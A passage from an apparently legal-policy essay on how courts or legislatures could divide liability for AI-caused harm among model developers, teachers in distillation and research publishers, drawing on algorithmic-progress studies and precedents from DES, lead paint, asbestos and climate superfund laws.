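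The first examples usually help most. Hu and colleagues' model improved noticeably with fewer than 920 examples, while Lambert expected DeepSeek to gain almost nothing from 150,000. Both could be true, because a developer that already has a strong reasoning model has less to learn. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1, so MiniMax may not have needed much of its 100 billion. More data can even do harm, and Lambert reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

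### Training the student with and without the teacher

For a better estimate, an expert would need to take the last copy of Elm's model saved before training on Birch's answers began, then repeat the rest of the training twice, once with those answers and once without them. Everything else should stay the same, including the other data and the compute. The expert would then test both versions on the dangerous task itself, such as breaking into a simulated hospital network, with the tools that Elm's model had in the real attack.

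If Elm used reinforcement learning after distillation, the expert must repeat that stage too. The version trained without Birch's answers might catch up then, as Millidge would predict, in which case testing the two versions earlier would exaggerate Birch's contribution. The expert should also train each version several times, because training involves random choices and a single pair could differ by luck.

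Deciding what should replace the missing answers is harder. If nothing replaces them, the comparison measures what Elm's model gained from Birch's data. If the expert substitutes answers that Elm could have obtained elsewhere at the time, the comparison measures how much it mattered that Birch's answers were available. Millidge's argument that Chinese developers could hire experts instead concerns only the second measurement, so it does not show that the student models learned little from Claude.

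The difference in scores then needs to be converted into compute or time, which are more useful to a court, because a 40% smaller gap does not mean that the teacher caused 40% of the damage. If a tenfold increase in compute usually raises the score by *b* points, an advantage of *d* points is equivalent to using 10^(*d*/*b*) times as much compute. If developers usually gain *m* points a month, the same advantage is equivalent to *d*/*m* months of progress.

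For an invented example, suppose that tenfold compute adds 40 points on the hospital test, and developers gain 4 points a month. The expert gets these results:

| Version of Elm's model | Successful break-ins | Compute needed to match the real model | Delay in reaching the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Birch's answers, as in reality | 60% | No extra | None |
| Trained on a competitor's answers instead | 54% | 1.4 times as much | 1.5 months |
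| Trained on no teacher's answers | 36% | 4 times as much | 6 months |

Suppose Elm released the real model on 1 January and it attacked the hospitals on 1 March. Without any teacher, Elm would not have had an equally capable model until about July, so the March attack would not have happened. With the competitor's answers instead of Birch's, Elm would have had one by mid-February, and the attack could still have happened on 1 March. Birch would argue that its answers were therefore not a but-for cause. That argument would be stronger if the attack had come in December, because by then Elm could have built the model without a teacher.

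If Elm had used both teachers, each teacher's developer could point to the other teacher in the same way. A court that accepted both arguments would hold neither developer responsible, even though the two teachers together had brought the danger forward by six months. The court would do better to measure the teachers' combined contribution first, then divide it between the developers.

The conversion assumes steady progress, so an expert should give a range of months instead of one number. Lambert doubts that distillation's effect will be easy to measure as a time gap. Repeating even the later stages of training would be expensive for a model as large as K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The expert could use a smaller model, but the Qwen results suggest that the benefit of distillation depends partly on the student's size.

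Elm also controls the saved copies and the training data. If it has deleted them, or a court cannot make it hand them over, the expert may have only the finished weights, and there is no reliable way to remove a teacher's influence from those. If Elm cooperates, it has a reason to make the version without Birch's answers perform badly, since that could shift part of the loss to Birch. An independent expert should therefore run the comparison, and Birch should be able to inspect the settings.

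## Whether published research should carry a share

Elm used a training method from Cedar's paper, and in the earlier example the jury gave Cedar 8% of the fault, or $8 million. A paper differs from weights and outputs in ways that might justify leaving Cedar out. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects it as speech. Everyone who uses the method benefits from it, and most of them do nothing harmful with it. Cedar also could not know who its readers were, whereas Birch could at least look up Elm's account.

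A paper's contribution is also harder to measure than an earlier model's. An expert can retrain Elm's model without Birch's answers, but to remove Cedar's method, the expert must work out what Elm, and everyone else whose work Elm relied on, would have used instead.

### Separating better methods from more compute

Language models improve partly because developers use more compute and partly because developers learn to get more out of the same compute. Researchers call the second kind of improvement algorithmic progress and usually measure it by how much compute it saves. A new method that reaches the same score with half the compute counts as a twofold improvement.

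Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made an influential early estimate from about 231 models covering 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*L* is the error, *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that each year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as a fixed percentage increase in *N* and *D*, so a 2020 model performs like a larger 2015 model. With the percentages that best fitted the data, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The uncertainty was large, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months in the published version. Growth in compute contributed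 more to performance than algorithmic progress did.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho revisits the estimate. He concedes that it assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. But his best guess, which includes later stages of training, is now a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He also thinks much of the gain came from better data.

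An annual rate of algorithmic progress does not show which papers mattered. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the tested improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate figures gives 21.7. An expert who measured each paper's improvement alone would therefore credit the papers with more than they achieved together.

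For the largest models, methods matter much less than compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, but the compute behind the best model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Methods matter more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold, and shared and proprietary techniques contributed about equally. Cedar's contribution could therefore be substantial if Elm built a small, efficient model, but minor if Elm relied on an enormous amount of compute.

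In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the contributions of methods and data separately. They chose a published training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Better data accounted for a factor of 12.0 and better recipes for a factor of 3.7. They caution that new methods may have mattered mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot show. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) similarly warns that efficiency figures leave out the progress that first made an ability achievable. A small factor may therefore understate a paper's contribution.

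An expert could also count the same contribution twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, argues that one widely quoted estimate of algorithmic progress mostly reflects distillation. If the expert used such an estimate to measure what papers had added to Elm's model, Cedar would be held liable for some of what Birch's answers contributed.

### Who would get the credit for the transformer

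The transformer is the design behind almost all current language models, so it is a good test of whether anyone can assign credit for a method. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in June 2017. Their paper relied on attention, a technique other researchers had introduced in 2014. OpenAI used the transformer for its first GPT model in 2018. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published advice on how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data, and in 2022 DeepMind researchers corrected that advice in their paper on the Chinchilla model.

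Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much each step had added by 2023 relative to the LSTM, the design the transformer replaced. The factors multiply, so the table gives each step's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Dividing compute as the Chinchilla paper advised | 3.7 times | 16% |
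| The other improvements they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All of these together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

On these figures, "Attention Is All You Need", Google's 2017 paper introducing the transformer, deserves most of the credit for a decade of algorithmic progress. But the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77 times for the training runs of 2017 and several hundred times for those of 2023. The advantage grew as other companies built larger computer clusters, and it seems odd to increase Google's share of a loss because its competitors spent more money.

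The share also depends on which earlier technology an expert uses as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large transformers that use mixture of experts, a later improvement. The efficiency advantage of these models over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. An expert who starts counting in 2016 would therefore give the 2017 transformer paper a large share, while one who starts in 2018 would give it none, because the transformer would already be part of the baseline.

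These numbers are also uncertain, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights and the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

### What would have happened without the paper

All these figures compare a method with an older one. They don't show what would have happened if its authors had never published it, because someone else might have discovered the same method.

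Suppose Cedar published its method in January 2024, and another group would have published it that July. Cedar's paper then made the method available only six months early, however useful the method turned out to be. If Elm trained its model in March 2024, it had the method only because of Cedar. If Elm trained it in 2026, the other group's paper would have been available for well over a year. But Elm may also have used later research that built on Cedar's paper, and some of that research might have come six months later too. Without Cedar's paper, the 2026 model would therefore have arrived between zero and six months later.

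If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of *k* each year, six months of general progress reduces it by a factor of √*k*. That factor is 1.1 using Patel and Han's figure for published recipes (1.24 a year), 1.7 using the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, and 3.2 using Ho's latest guess. All three are far below 352.

Cedar's effect on the hospitals' loss might also be small. If the same attack would have happened six months later and done the same damage, Cedar only brought the loss forward. At 5% interest, losing $100 million six months early costs about $2.4 million. But if the hospitals were about to replace their vulnerable systems, an attack six months later could have failed.

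Nobody can observe what would have happened without Cedar's paper, so the best evidence is how often researchers make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is common. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) supports him. In 34 of the 80 papers checked by hand, the text or citations acknowledged an independent simultaneous discovery. Those papers came from a search for such cases, so 34 in 80 is not the rate for science as a whole.

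*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions a machine learning example, the image-recognition networks GoogLeNet and VGG, which separate teams developed in parallel. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is a more recent case. OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the training method. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published a version of the technique that November, and DeepSeek and Moonshot each published one in January 2025. If any one of these groups had released nothing, other developers would still have had a similar method within a few months. But the later groups were not entirely independent, because o1 had already shown that something of the kind worked.

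*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) suggests otherwise. It searched papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, for pairs that appeared in the same year, had no authors in common and influenced later work in nearly the same way. After filtering, 162 of about 484,000 pairs remained, and only four of those were on the same topic. Simultaneous discoveries appeared to be about ten times rarer than in physics.

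This may reflect how AI researchers publish more than how replaceable their papers are. They post drafts online as soon as they finish them. A team that sees its idea in someone else's draft will often cite the draft and publish a follow-up, and the study then counts the two papers as a sequence. A court should therefore not treat the lack of a rival paper as proof that nobody else was close. Drafts, code and emails from other laboratories would be better evidence.

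If two groups published at about the same time, an expert should first estimate what would have happened without either paper, as with two teacher models.

### A mushroom guide and a murder manual

Even a precise estimate would not make Cedar liable. Two federal appeals decisions show how far American courts will hold publishers responsible for what readers do with a text.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe, became critically ill, and both needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, an American publisher that had bought copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book.

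The court in *Winter* refused to apply strict product liability because the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and binding may be. The judges also thought that liability without fault could seriously discourage people from sharing ideas. They rejected the negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books unless it takes on that duty voluntarily, for example by guaranteeing what it prints. Drug and Device Law Blog (2023) describes *Winter* as the most widely followed decision on limiting product liability to tangible things.

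Cedar wrote its paper, so it cannot rely on the part of *Winter* that concerns publishers who only distribute other people's work. The court did not decide what the book's authors owed. The complaint against Cedar also differs from the one in *Winter* because the danger came from a method that worked rather than from errors like those in the mushroom guide.

The Fourth Circuit's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997) is a closer comparison. In 1993 James Perry, a contract killer, murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. He had followed many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual from Paladin Press, including those on the type of rifle and the homemade silencer. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

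Paladin argued that the First Amendment gave it a complete defense, but for the purposes of that argument it agreed that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders. The court held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim. Even without that admission, the court added, a jury could have inferred the intent from the book's declared purpose, its enthusiastic treatment of murder, Paladin's marketing and the lack of any other genuine use. According to IBPA's *First Amendment takes a hit in Paladin Press case*, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, Paladin's insurer decided not to risk a jury trial, and Paladin withdrew the book.

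The most important passage for Cedar is the court's qualification that the First Amendment may sometimes rule out liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information. Ordinary negligence depends heavily on foreseeability, so if courts adopt this qualification, the hospitals would need to show something close to intent to help attackers.

The First Amendment does not protect all careless speech. *First Amendment Imperialism and the Constitutionalization of Tort Liability*, a law review article, gives the example of someone who tells a visitor that a ladder is safe when they should know it has a weak rung. If the visitor falls, the speaker can be liable in negligence. The hospitals might use this argument if Elm had relied on a careless assurance from Cedar, as with Alder's safety announcement, but not merely because Cedar had described the method.

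### A methods paper, working code and a guide to harm

An ordinary methods paper would probably create no liability. Cedar explained how to train models more efficiently, which has many harmless uses, and wrote for no particular reader. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, contrasts general bomb-making instructions with a guide written for a terrorist group on how to blow up a specific building. Tone works for FIRE, a free-speech organisation that opposes broad liability for AI speech, but his distinction fits both *Winter* and *Rice*. Even without the First Amendment, the hospitals would have trouble showing that the harm was foreseeable. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, methods whose benefits grow with compute can look unremarkable in small experiments, so Cedar may not have known how powerful its method would become.

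Working code is harder to classify. In *Winter*, the court accepted that aeronautical charts are products and compared them to a compass, but it called a book on how to use a compass "pure thought and expression". The court also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product. Cedar's paper is like the book, but its code is more like the compass, because Elm could run the code without understanding the method. A product liability claim would still be weak, because Cedar gave the code away and it did what Cedar had designed it to do.

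The hospitals would have a better chance if the code were specifically useful for crime. The judges in *Rice* cited *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), in which two defendants distributed a program that helped people record and analyse illegal bets. The Ninth Circuit held that the program was too closely tied to crime for the First Amendment to protect it. General training code is much less closely tied to crime. A program that searches hospital networks for weaknesses is more like the betting program, although hospitals' own security staff might use it too. If Cedar had released a trained model with its code, a court should treat the model's weights the same way as Alder's.

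Suppose instead that Cedar had published a step-by-step guide to training a model to disable hospitals, and had advertised it to extortionists. Under *Rice*, the hospitals could then bring a claim and use the advertising as evidence of intent. They would still have to prove that the guide had substantially helped Elm. In *Rice*, the many close matches between the book and the murders were enough for a jury to find substantial help. Elm's training records might show similar matches with Cedar's guide.

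Some papers describe an attack in equal detail so that others can defend against it. The *Rice* factors favour the publisher of such a paper, because it has a genuine lawful use and an audience of defenders. An author who warned the affected hospitals before publication would have further evidence of good intentions.

### The case for charging publishers

A successful method helps every developer, not just the people who download it, as Alder's weights did. Someone who publishes a method may therefore add more danger in total than a company that releases one model, and can't withdraw the method once it is public. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could restrain advanced AI, explains that algorithmic progress may eventually let people train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, or in the extreme case on a single consumer graphics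 chip.

Exempting papers is also inconsistent. If Alder must pay for publishing weights but Cedar owes nothing for publishing a method, a company could avoid liability by releasing a complete recipe and dataset and leaving others to run the training. The public would face much the same danger somewhat later, and whoever did the training would spend more.

The 50-fold saving that Mertens and colleagues found supports the claim that better methods bring powerful models within reach of more people. Gundlach and colleagues found that large developers gain most from new algorithms, which seems to weaken the argument about small clusters. For training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, they estimate that algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would predict. But 10¹⁶ operations is a billionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk,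 so the 50-fold saving is more relevant to a company like Elm.

A better reply is that speeding up everyone also speeds up defenders. The method that improved Elm's model may also have improved the tools other hospitals use to find weaknesses in their networks. In a lawsuit over one attack, the court would count Cedar's contribution to the attacker but not to the defences that worked.

The argument also concerns the total danger from all models, while the hospitals' claim concerns only one. Cedar's paper could have had a large effect on the whole field even if Elm would have finished its model only a week later without it. Many small payments across many lawsuits could in principle add up to the right total, but proving a week's acceleration would often cost more than the payment.

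### The case against

Cedar receives almost none of the benefit of its paper. Suppose publishing a method would save other developers $1 billion and cause $10 million of expected harm. Society would gain from publication, but Cedar would lose $10 million if it had to pay for the harm and could not charge for the savings.

A company may publish out of self-interest, to attract researchers or because it sells models that use the method. Alder could also complain that it earned nothing from most of the people who used the weights it gave away, but it could have kept some control by offering its model as an online service. Cedar has no similar way to let everyone use a method while watching what they do with it. It could share the paper only with people it trusts, but then most of the benefit would disappear.

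Liability could also deter safety research. Papers that test safeguards often explain how to defeat them, so they may be more directly connected to an attack than a paper on efficient training. Tone notes that even unsuccessful lawsuits impose a heavy burden on speakers. A legislature could exempt safety research, but the same method can make a model both safer and more capable. Constitutional AI, for instance, trains a model to follow written principles, and Gundlach and colleagues list it among the methods that make models more useful. Exempting universities, as the ARCH Act does, would not protect safety researchers who work for companies. Some companies might respond to liability by keeping all their methods secret.

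The remaining objection is that there is no natural place to stop tracing liability back through earlier work. Cedar's method may improve on the transformer, which relied on attention, which relied on decades of work on neural networks. Justice Corrigan made a similar complaint in *T.H.* about a drug company owing a duty after it had sold the drug.

Replaceability provides a partial answer. If someone else would have published an old method long before Elm needed it, its direct contribution to Elm's model is zero, and a court need not examine that contribution further. But the method's early publication may also have sped up later research, and a court would have to guess by how much. A fixed cut-off date would be easier to apply, but it would not protect a recent paper that made no difference unless the court also considered replaceability.

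The case against making publishers share liability is stronger for ordinary research than for work meant to help attackers. An ordinary publisher's share would usually be small and very uncertain, while the threat of a lawsuit would affect every author. A rule limited to publishers who intend to help attackers would deter few legitimate papers and would not need a new legal principle.

If Cedar owes nothing, the court must still reassign its 8%. Dividing it among the other three in proportion to their fault would raise Elm's share to 65.2%, Alder's to 21.7% and Birch's to 13.0%. Giving it all to Elm would raise Elm's share to 68% and leave Alder's at 20% and Birch's at 12%. This seems fairer, since Elm chose to use a public method to build a hacking model, and neither Alder nor Birch had anything to do with that choice. But if Elm were bankrupt and each company owed only its own share, the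 hospitals would collect $32 million from Alder and Birch, instead of about $34.8 million under the proportional split.

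## Choosing the period: current market share or contribution over time

The jury in the hospital example divided the loss by weighing each company's fault, without a formula. A legislature that wants more predictable results could prescribe a formula, and would then have to decide which years the formula covers. A market-share rule covers only the time around the harm, while a cumulative contribution rule goes back to a chosen starting year.

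### Four companies and a $100 billion loss

Suppose an AI model causes $100 billion of damage in 2026. Company D released the model that year, having built it using training methods that company A published in 2023 and 2025 and weights that company B released in 2024. Company E also released a model in 2026, but developed it independently, and that model did not contribute to the damage.

In this example, everyone accepts an expert's scores for what each company added to the frontier. A gets 40 points for 2023 and 20 for 2025, B gets 25 for 2024, D gets 5 for 2026, and E gets 10 for 2026. The table shows what each company would owe, in billions of dollars.

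| Rule | A | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market share in 2026 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Contributions since 2023, counted equally | 60.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Contributions since 2023, halved for each year of age | 41.4 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Contributions since 2024, counted equally | 33.3 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Contributions since 2025, counted equally | 57.1 | 0 | 14.3 | 28.6 |
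| Contributions in 2026 only | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

The third row discounts old contributions. If a contribution keeps a fraction *r* of its value each year, *c* points from year *t* count as *c* × *r*^(2026 − *t*) in 2026. If *r* is one half, A's 40 points from 2023 count as 5 and its 20 points from 2025 count as 10. B's 25 points count as 6.25, and D and E keep their 5 and 10 points. The total is 36.25, so A owes 15/36.25, or 41.4%.

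The starting year can matter more than the choice between the two rules. Switching from equally counted contributions to market share saves A $10 billion, but moving the start from 2023 to 2024 saves A $26.7 billion. B's bill rises by two-thirds if the start moves to 2024 and disappears if the start moves to 2025.

As the discount gets steeper, the shares under a contribution rule approach those in the last row, where E owes two-thirds of the loss. They do not approach the shares under a market-share rule.

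### The DES cases

Market-share liability came from cases about DES, a synthetic hormone that drug companies sold from 1947 to 1971 to prevent miscarriages. Some women whose mothers had taken it developed cancer or precancerous growths, often so much later that nobody could tell which company had made the pills.

Judith Sindell sued 11 of the roughly 200 makers of DES. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Justice Stanley Mosk of the California Supreme Court held that she could recover if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would owe damages in proportion to its sales unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it first made DES after Sindell was born. Mosk expected that, over many cases, each maker's liability would match the injury it had caused.

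In *Sindell*, the relevant sales were those from around the time of the pregnancy, decades before the lawsuit. If a court applied *Sindell* to an attack that used an unidentified AI model, it should therefore use market shares from when the attacker obtained the model. Those could differ considerably from the shares at the time of the attack.

New York's highest court took a different approach in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989). Chief Judge Sol Wachtler noted that about 300 companies had made DES, entering and leaving the market throughout the 24 years. California's courts had spent years trying to establish market shares for smaller areas before settling on national figures, so he adopted a national market from the start. He based liability on the risk each company had created for the public at large, accepting that a company's national share might not match the injuries it had caused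 in New York.

As a result, a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy could not escape liability by proving that its pills had not injured the plaintiff, perhaps because they looked different or it had supplied only certain drugstores. Wachtler considered such an escape a windfall because it had nothing to do with how culpable the company was.

He did not specify which years' sales to count, but his reasoning would support counting all 24. *Hymowitz* is therefore quite close to a cumulative contribution rule, even though it uses sales. Sales could measure contribution because all DES was chemically identical, so a company that sold twice as many pills created about twice the risk. AI models differ much more from one another.

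Rostron (2004) points out in *Beyond Market Share Liability* that courts have applied the theory to very few products because they require the products to be identical. He would extend proportional liability to products that pose different levels of risk. Applied to AI, his approach would require evidence of each model's danger as well as its sales.

Wisconsin had already adopted a rule that depends less on sales. In *Collins v. Eli Lilly Co.* (1984), its supreme court thought each company's share of the DES market was nearly impossible to prove. It told juries to divide the loss by how much each company had contributed to the risk, an approach known as risk contribution. Juries could consider whether a company had tested DES, warned about it, or kept selling it after learning of the danger, along with its market share if a party could prove it. A company could still avoid liability by showing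 that its pills could not have reached the plaintiff's mother, given when and where it sold them.

*Collins* also let juries consider whether a company had helped to get DES approved and whether it had led or followed others into the market. By 1951 the Food and Drug Administration had stopped requiring applications from new makers of DES for pregnancy use, so the companies that had got the drug approved made it easier for others to enter. A jury could therefore base part of an early maker's liability on what it had enabled competitors to do, which is the closest the DES cases come to assigning liability for a capability spillover.

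Wachtler called Wisconsin's approach the most refined of those he considered, but he rejected it because New York had hundreds of DES cases and juries would have to assess scores of companies in each. That objection is much weaker for a single AI disaster with four possible contributors.

### Lead paint over a century

Lawyers later tried to use these rules against companies that had made lead pigment for house paint. The paint on an old wall could date from almost any time since the house was built, whereas a pregnancy lasts nine months.

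The Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected market-share liability in *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997). The case concerned a young child whom hospitals had treated for lead poisoning in 1990 and 1991. According to Casebriefs' *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association*, the relevant period was about 100 years, and companies had entered and left the market during it, so some might have to pay even though they made no pigment when the house was painted. Pigments also differed in toxicity, so dividing the loss by sales would make companies with less harmful pigments pay too much.

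A New York court refused to extend *Hymowitz* to lead paint for similar reasons. LexPlug's *Brenner v. American Cyanamid Co* reports that the court objected to an indeterminate 29-year period from 1926 to 1955. The court also noted that pigment makers did not control how much pigment went into the paint or how well owners maintained their walls.

Wisconsin reached the opposite result. Steven Thomas, born in 1990, had suffered lead poisoning while living in two Milwaukee houses built in 1900 and 1905. Tests identified the pigment as white lead carbonate but did not identify its maker. The trial judge dismissed his claims against seven pigment makers, partly because the paint could have been applied at any time in almost 100 years, which left them no real defence. In *Thomas ex rel. Gramling v. Mallett* (2005), Justice Louis Butler's majority opinion extended *Collins* to the pigment makers.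 The majority thought the makers were in effect asking to be excused because they had got away with their negligence for so long. A dissent objected that some of them might pay for an injury they could not have caused, and that no other state allowed such claims on similar facts.

The Wisconsin legislature responded with a statute that calls *Thomas* an "improperly expansive" use of risk contribution. According to the text on FindLaw, a plaintiff who cannot identify a product's maker must now sue the companies that accounted for at least 80% of the state's sales during the relevant period. The products must be chemically identical. A company is not liable if it stopped selling the product more than 25 years before the claim arose. Each liable company owes only its own share.

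The long period that troubled the court in *Skipworth* should be less of a problem for AI. In the four-company example, the period is only four years and the contributors are known. The court's concern about toxicity is harder to answer, because two models released in the same month can differ enormously in their ability to attack a power grid, and their sales are almost no guide to that difference.

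### Asbestos and the length of exposure

English courts have divided losses by how long each employer exposed a worker to asbestos. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), Vernon Barker had died of mesothelioma after exposure to asbestos in a six-week job in 1958, in a second job that lasted about six months in 1962, and on at least three later occasions as a self-employed plasterer. Nobody could prove which exposure had caused the cancer. His first employer was insolvent and had no known insurer, so his widow sued Corus, which had taken on the second employer's liabilities.

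An earlier decision allowed a victim to sue any employer that had negligently increased the risk of mesothelioma. In *Barker*, the House of Lords held that such an employer owed damages only in proportion to the risk it had created. Judges could estimate that risk from the length and intensity of each exposure and the type of asbestos. The majority thought that an employer should not pay for the whole disease if the victim had proved only that it added to the risk.

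The decision left families to bear the shares of the loss assigned to employers that no longer existed. Parliament reversed it for mesothelioma less than three months later, in the Compensation Act 2006, which imposed joint and several liability. When dividing the loss between employers, the court normally considers how long each was responsible for the exposure.

Parliament therefore kept length of exposure as a way to calculate shares, but changed who bears the share of an employer that cannot pay. A legislature could do the same for AI by dividing the loss according to cumulative contribution and still making liability joint and several.

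*Barker* continues to apply to other diseases. In *Heneghan v. Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), six employers were responsible for 35.2% of a man's exposure to asbestos before he died of lung cancer. They paid £61,600 of an agreed £175,000 in damages.

### The climate laws

New York and Vermont have passed laws that base liability on cumulative contribution. New York's Climate Change Superfund Act of 2024 would raise $75 billion over 25 years for flood defences and similar projects. According to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan* (2026), the act covers companies responsible for more than 1 billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions from 2000 to 2024. Emissions anywhere in the world count, and the state does not need to prove fault. Each company pays in proportion to its emissions, so one with 5% of the liable companies' total would owe $3.75 billion.

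Vermont's law, also from 2024, uses the same threshold but sets no total in advance and counts emissions from 1995 to 2024. A company that produced most of its fossil fuels in the late 1990s would therefore owe much more under Vermont's formula than under New York's.

Two federal judges have blocked New York's law. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* that Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled on 31 August that the federal Clean Air Act and the federal government's authority over foreign affairs displaced the state law. On 23 September, Judge P. Kevin Castel permanently barred its enforcement on the same two grounds. Jones (2026) notes in *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback* that the state had been due to send payment notices by June 2028. New York is appealing.

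The federal government has also sued over Vermont's law, according to the Justice Department's *New York Judge Blocks State of New York's Unconstitutional Climate Superfund Act* (2026). That challenge was still pending at the end of August. Law360's *High Court Case Looms Over State Climate Superfund Fights* reports that a pending Supreme Court case on climate lawsuits may matter more than Sannes's ruling.

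Neither judge cited the charge for past contributions as a reason for blocking the law, so the rulings do not settle whether an AI statute could impose such a charge. An AI statute would not conflict with the Clean Air Act, but a state that charged Chinese developers for their share of a disaster might face the foreign-affairs objection.

In AI cases, an exemption for small contributors should be available only to earlier developers. The emissions threshold exempts all small contributors, which makes sense when no single company caused a particular flood. But in the four-company example, applying a 10-point threshold to every company would exempt D, which released the harmful model.

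### Whether old contributions should count for less

None of the climate laws discounts old emissions, which makes physical sense because much of the carbon dioxide released in 2000 is still in the atmosphere, warming the planet in much the same way as carbon dioxide released in 2024. In asbestos cases, there is reason to give old contributions more weight. The risk of mesothelioma from a given exposure increases with the time since it happened, so a year of exposure early in a career usually adds more risk than a year near the end.

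AI contributions tend to lose importance over time because somebody else would often have made the same advance later, as with Cedar's paper. This is a reason to discount older contributions, but it does not show that they lose half their value each year. A method that nobody else would have found could still count in full after three years, while model weights might count for nothing after six months if a competitor had released better ones. A fixed rate is a rough substitute for estimating what each contribution changed.

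One advantage of a fixed rate over a deadline is that a delay before the harm doesn't by itself change anyone's share. Suppose D's model causes its damage in 2029 instead of 2026, and nobody contributes anything in the meantime. With annual halving, everyone's points fall to an eighth of their 2026 value, so the shares stay the same. But if the law counts only the five years before the harm, A's 40 points from 2023 no longer count, so its share falls from 60% to 33.3% and B's rises from 25% to 41.7%. That would move billions of dollars between the two companies because of a delay neither controlled.

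The ARCH Act's proximity factor would also avoid this sudden change, but without a set rate, a developer or its insurer could not easily predict what an old release might cost.

### Fairness, and newcomers who copy

Apportioning by market share works no better for A and B than it would have for Birch and Alder. It assigns A 50% of the liability because A is popular and B only 10%, although B's weights may have been essential to the harm. Cumulative contribution is at least an attempt to measure how much each contributed to the harm.

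However, neither rule treats D very fairly. If D had released its model a week before the damage and had 1% of the market, it would owe only $1 billion under a market-share rule. If contributions are counted equally, D owes $5 billion because it added little to the frontier. A company that only matched existing models by copying them would get no points, even if it removed every safeguard and released the result to anyone who wanted it.

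Part of the problem is that the scores measure progress at the frontier, while a developer who copies earlier work can increase the danger without advancing the frontier. A legislature should define contribution as anything that adds to the danger, including weakening safeguards and giving more people access to an existing ability.

The court could also set D's share first, according to its fault in building and releasing the model, and then divide the remainder between A and B according to their contributions. If D's share were 60%, as Elm's was in the hospital example, A would owe $28.2 billion and B $11.8 billion.

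This two-step method matters more if ordinary published research carries no liability. If A's papers are exempt and E is excluded, dividing liability by points alone would make B pay 83.3% and D, the company that released the harmful model, only 16.7%.

### Notice and retroactivity

A published its first methods in 2023, so if a legislature adopted a cumulative rule in 2026, A could fairly complain that it had no chance to change its behaviour. This complaint is weaker against a market-share rule, because that rule depends on sales around the time of the harm. Once the law is in force, a company can raise its prices to pay for insurance or leave the market.

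The complaint is weaker against judges than against legislatures, since court decisions normally apply to past conduct. *Sindell* made companies liable for pills they had sold decades before market-share liability existed, but the plaintiffs still had to show that selling DES had been wrongful at the time. A new formula would change how much A pays if its release was careless by the standards of 2023, while a strict liability statute would make A pay even for a careful release that was lawful when it happened.

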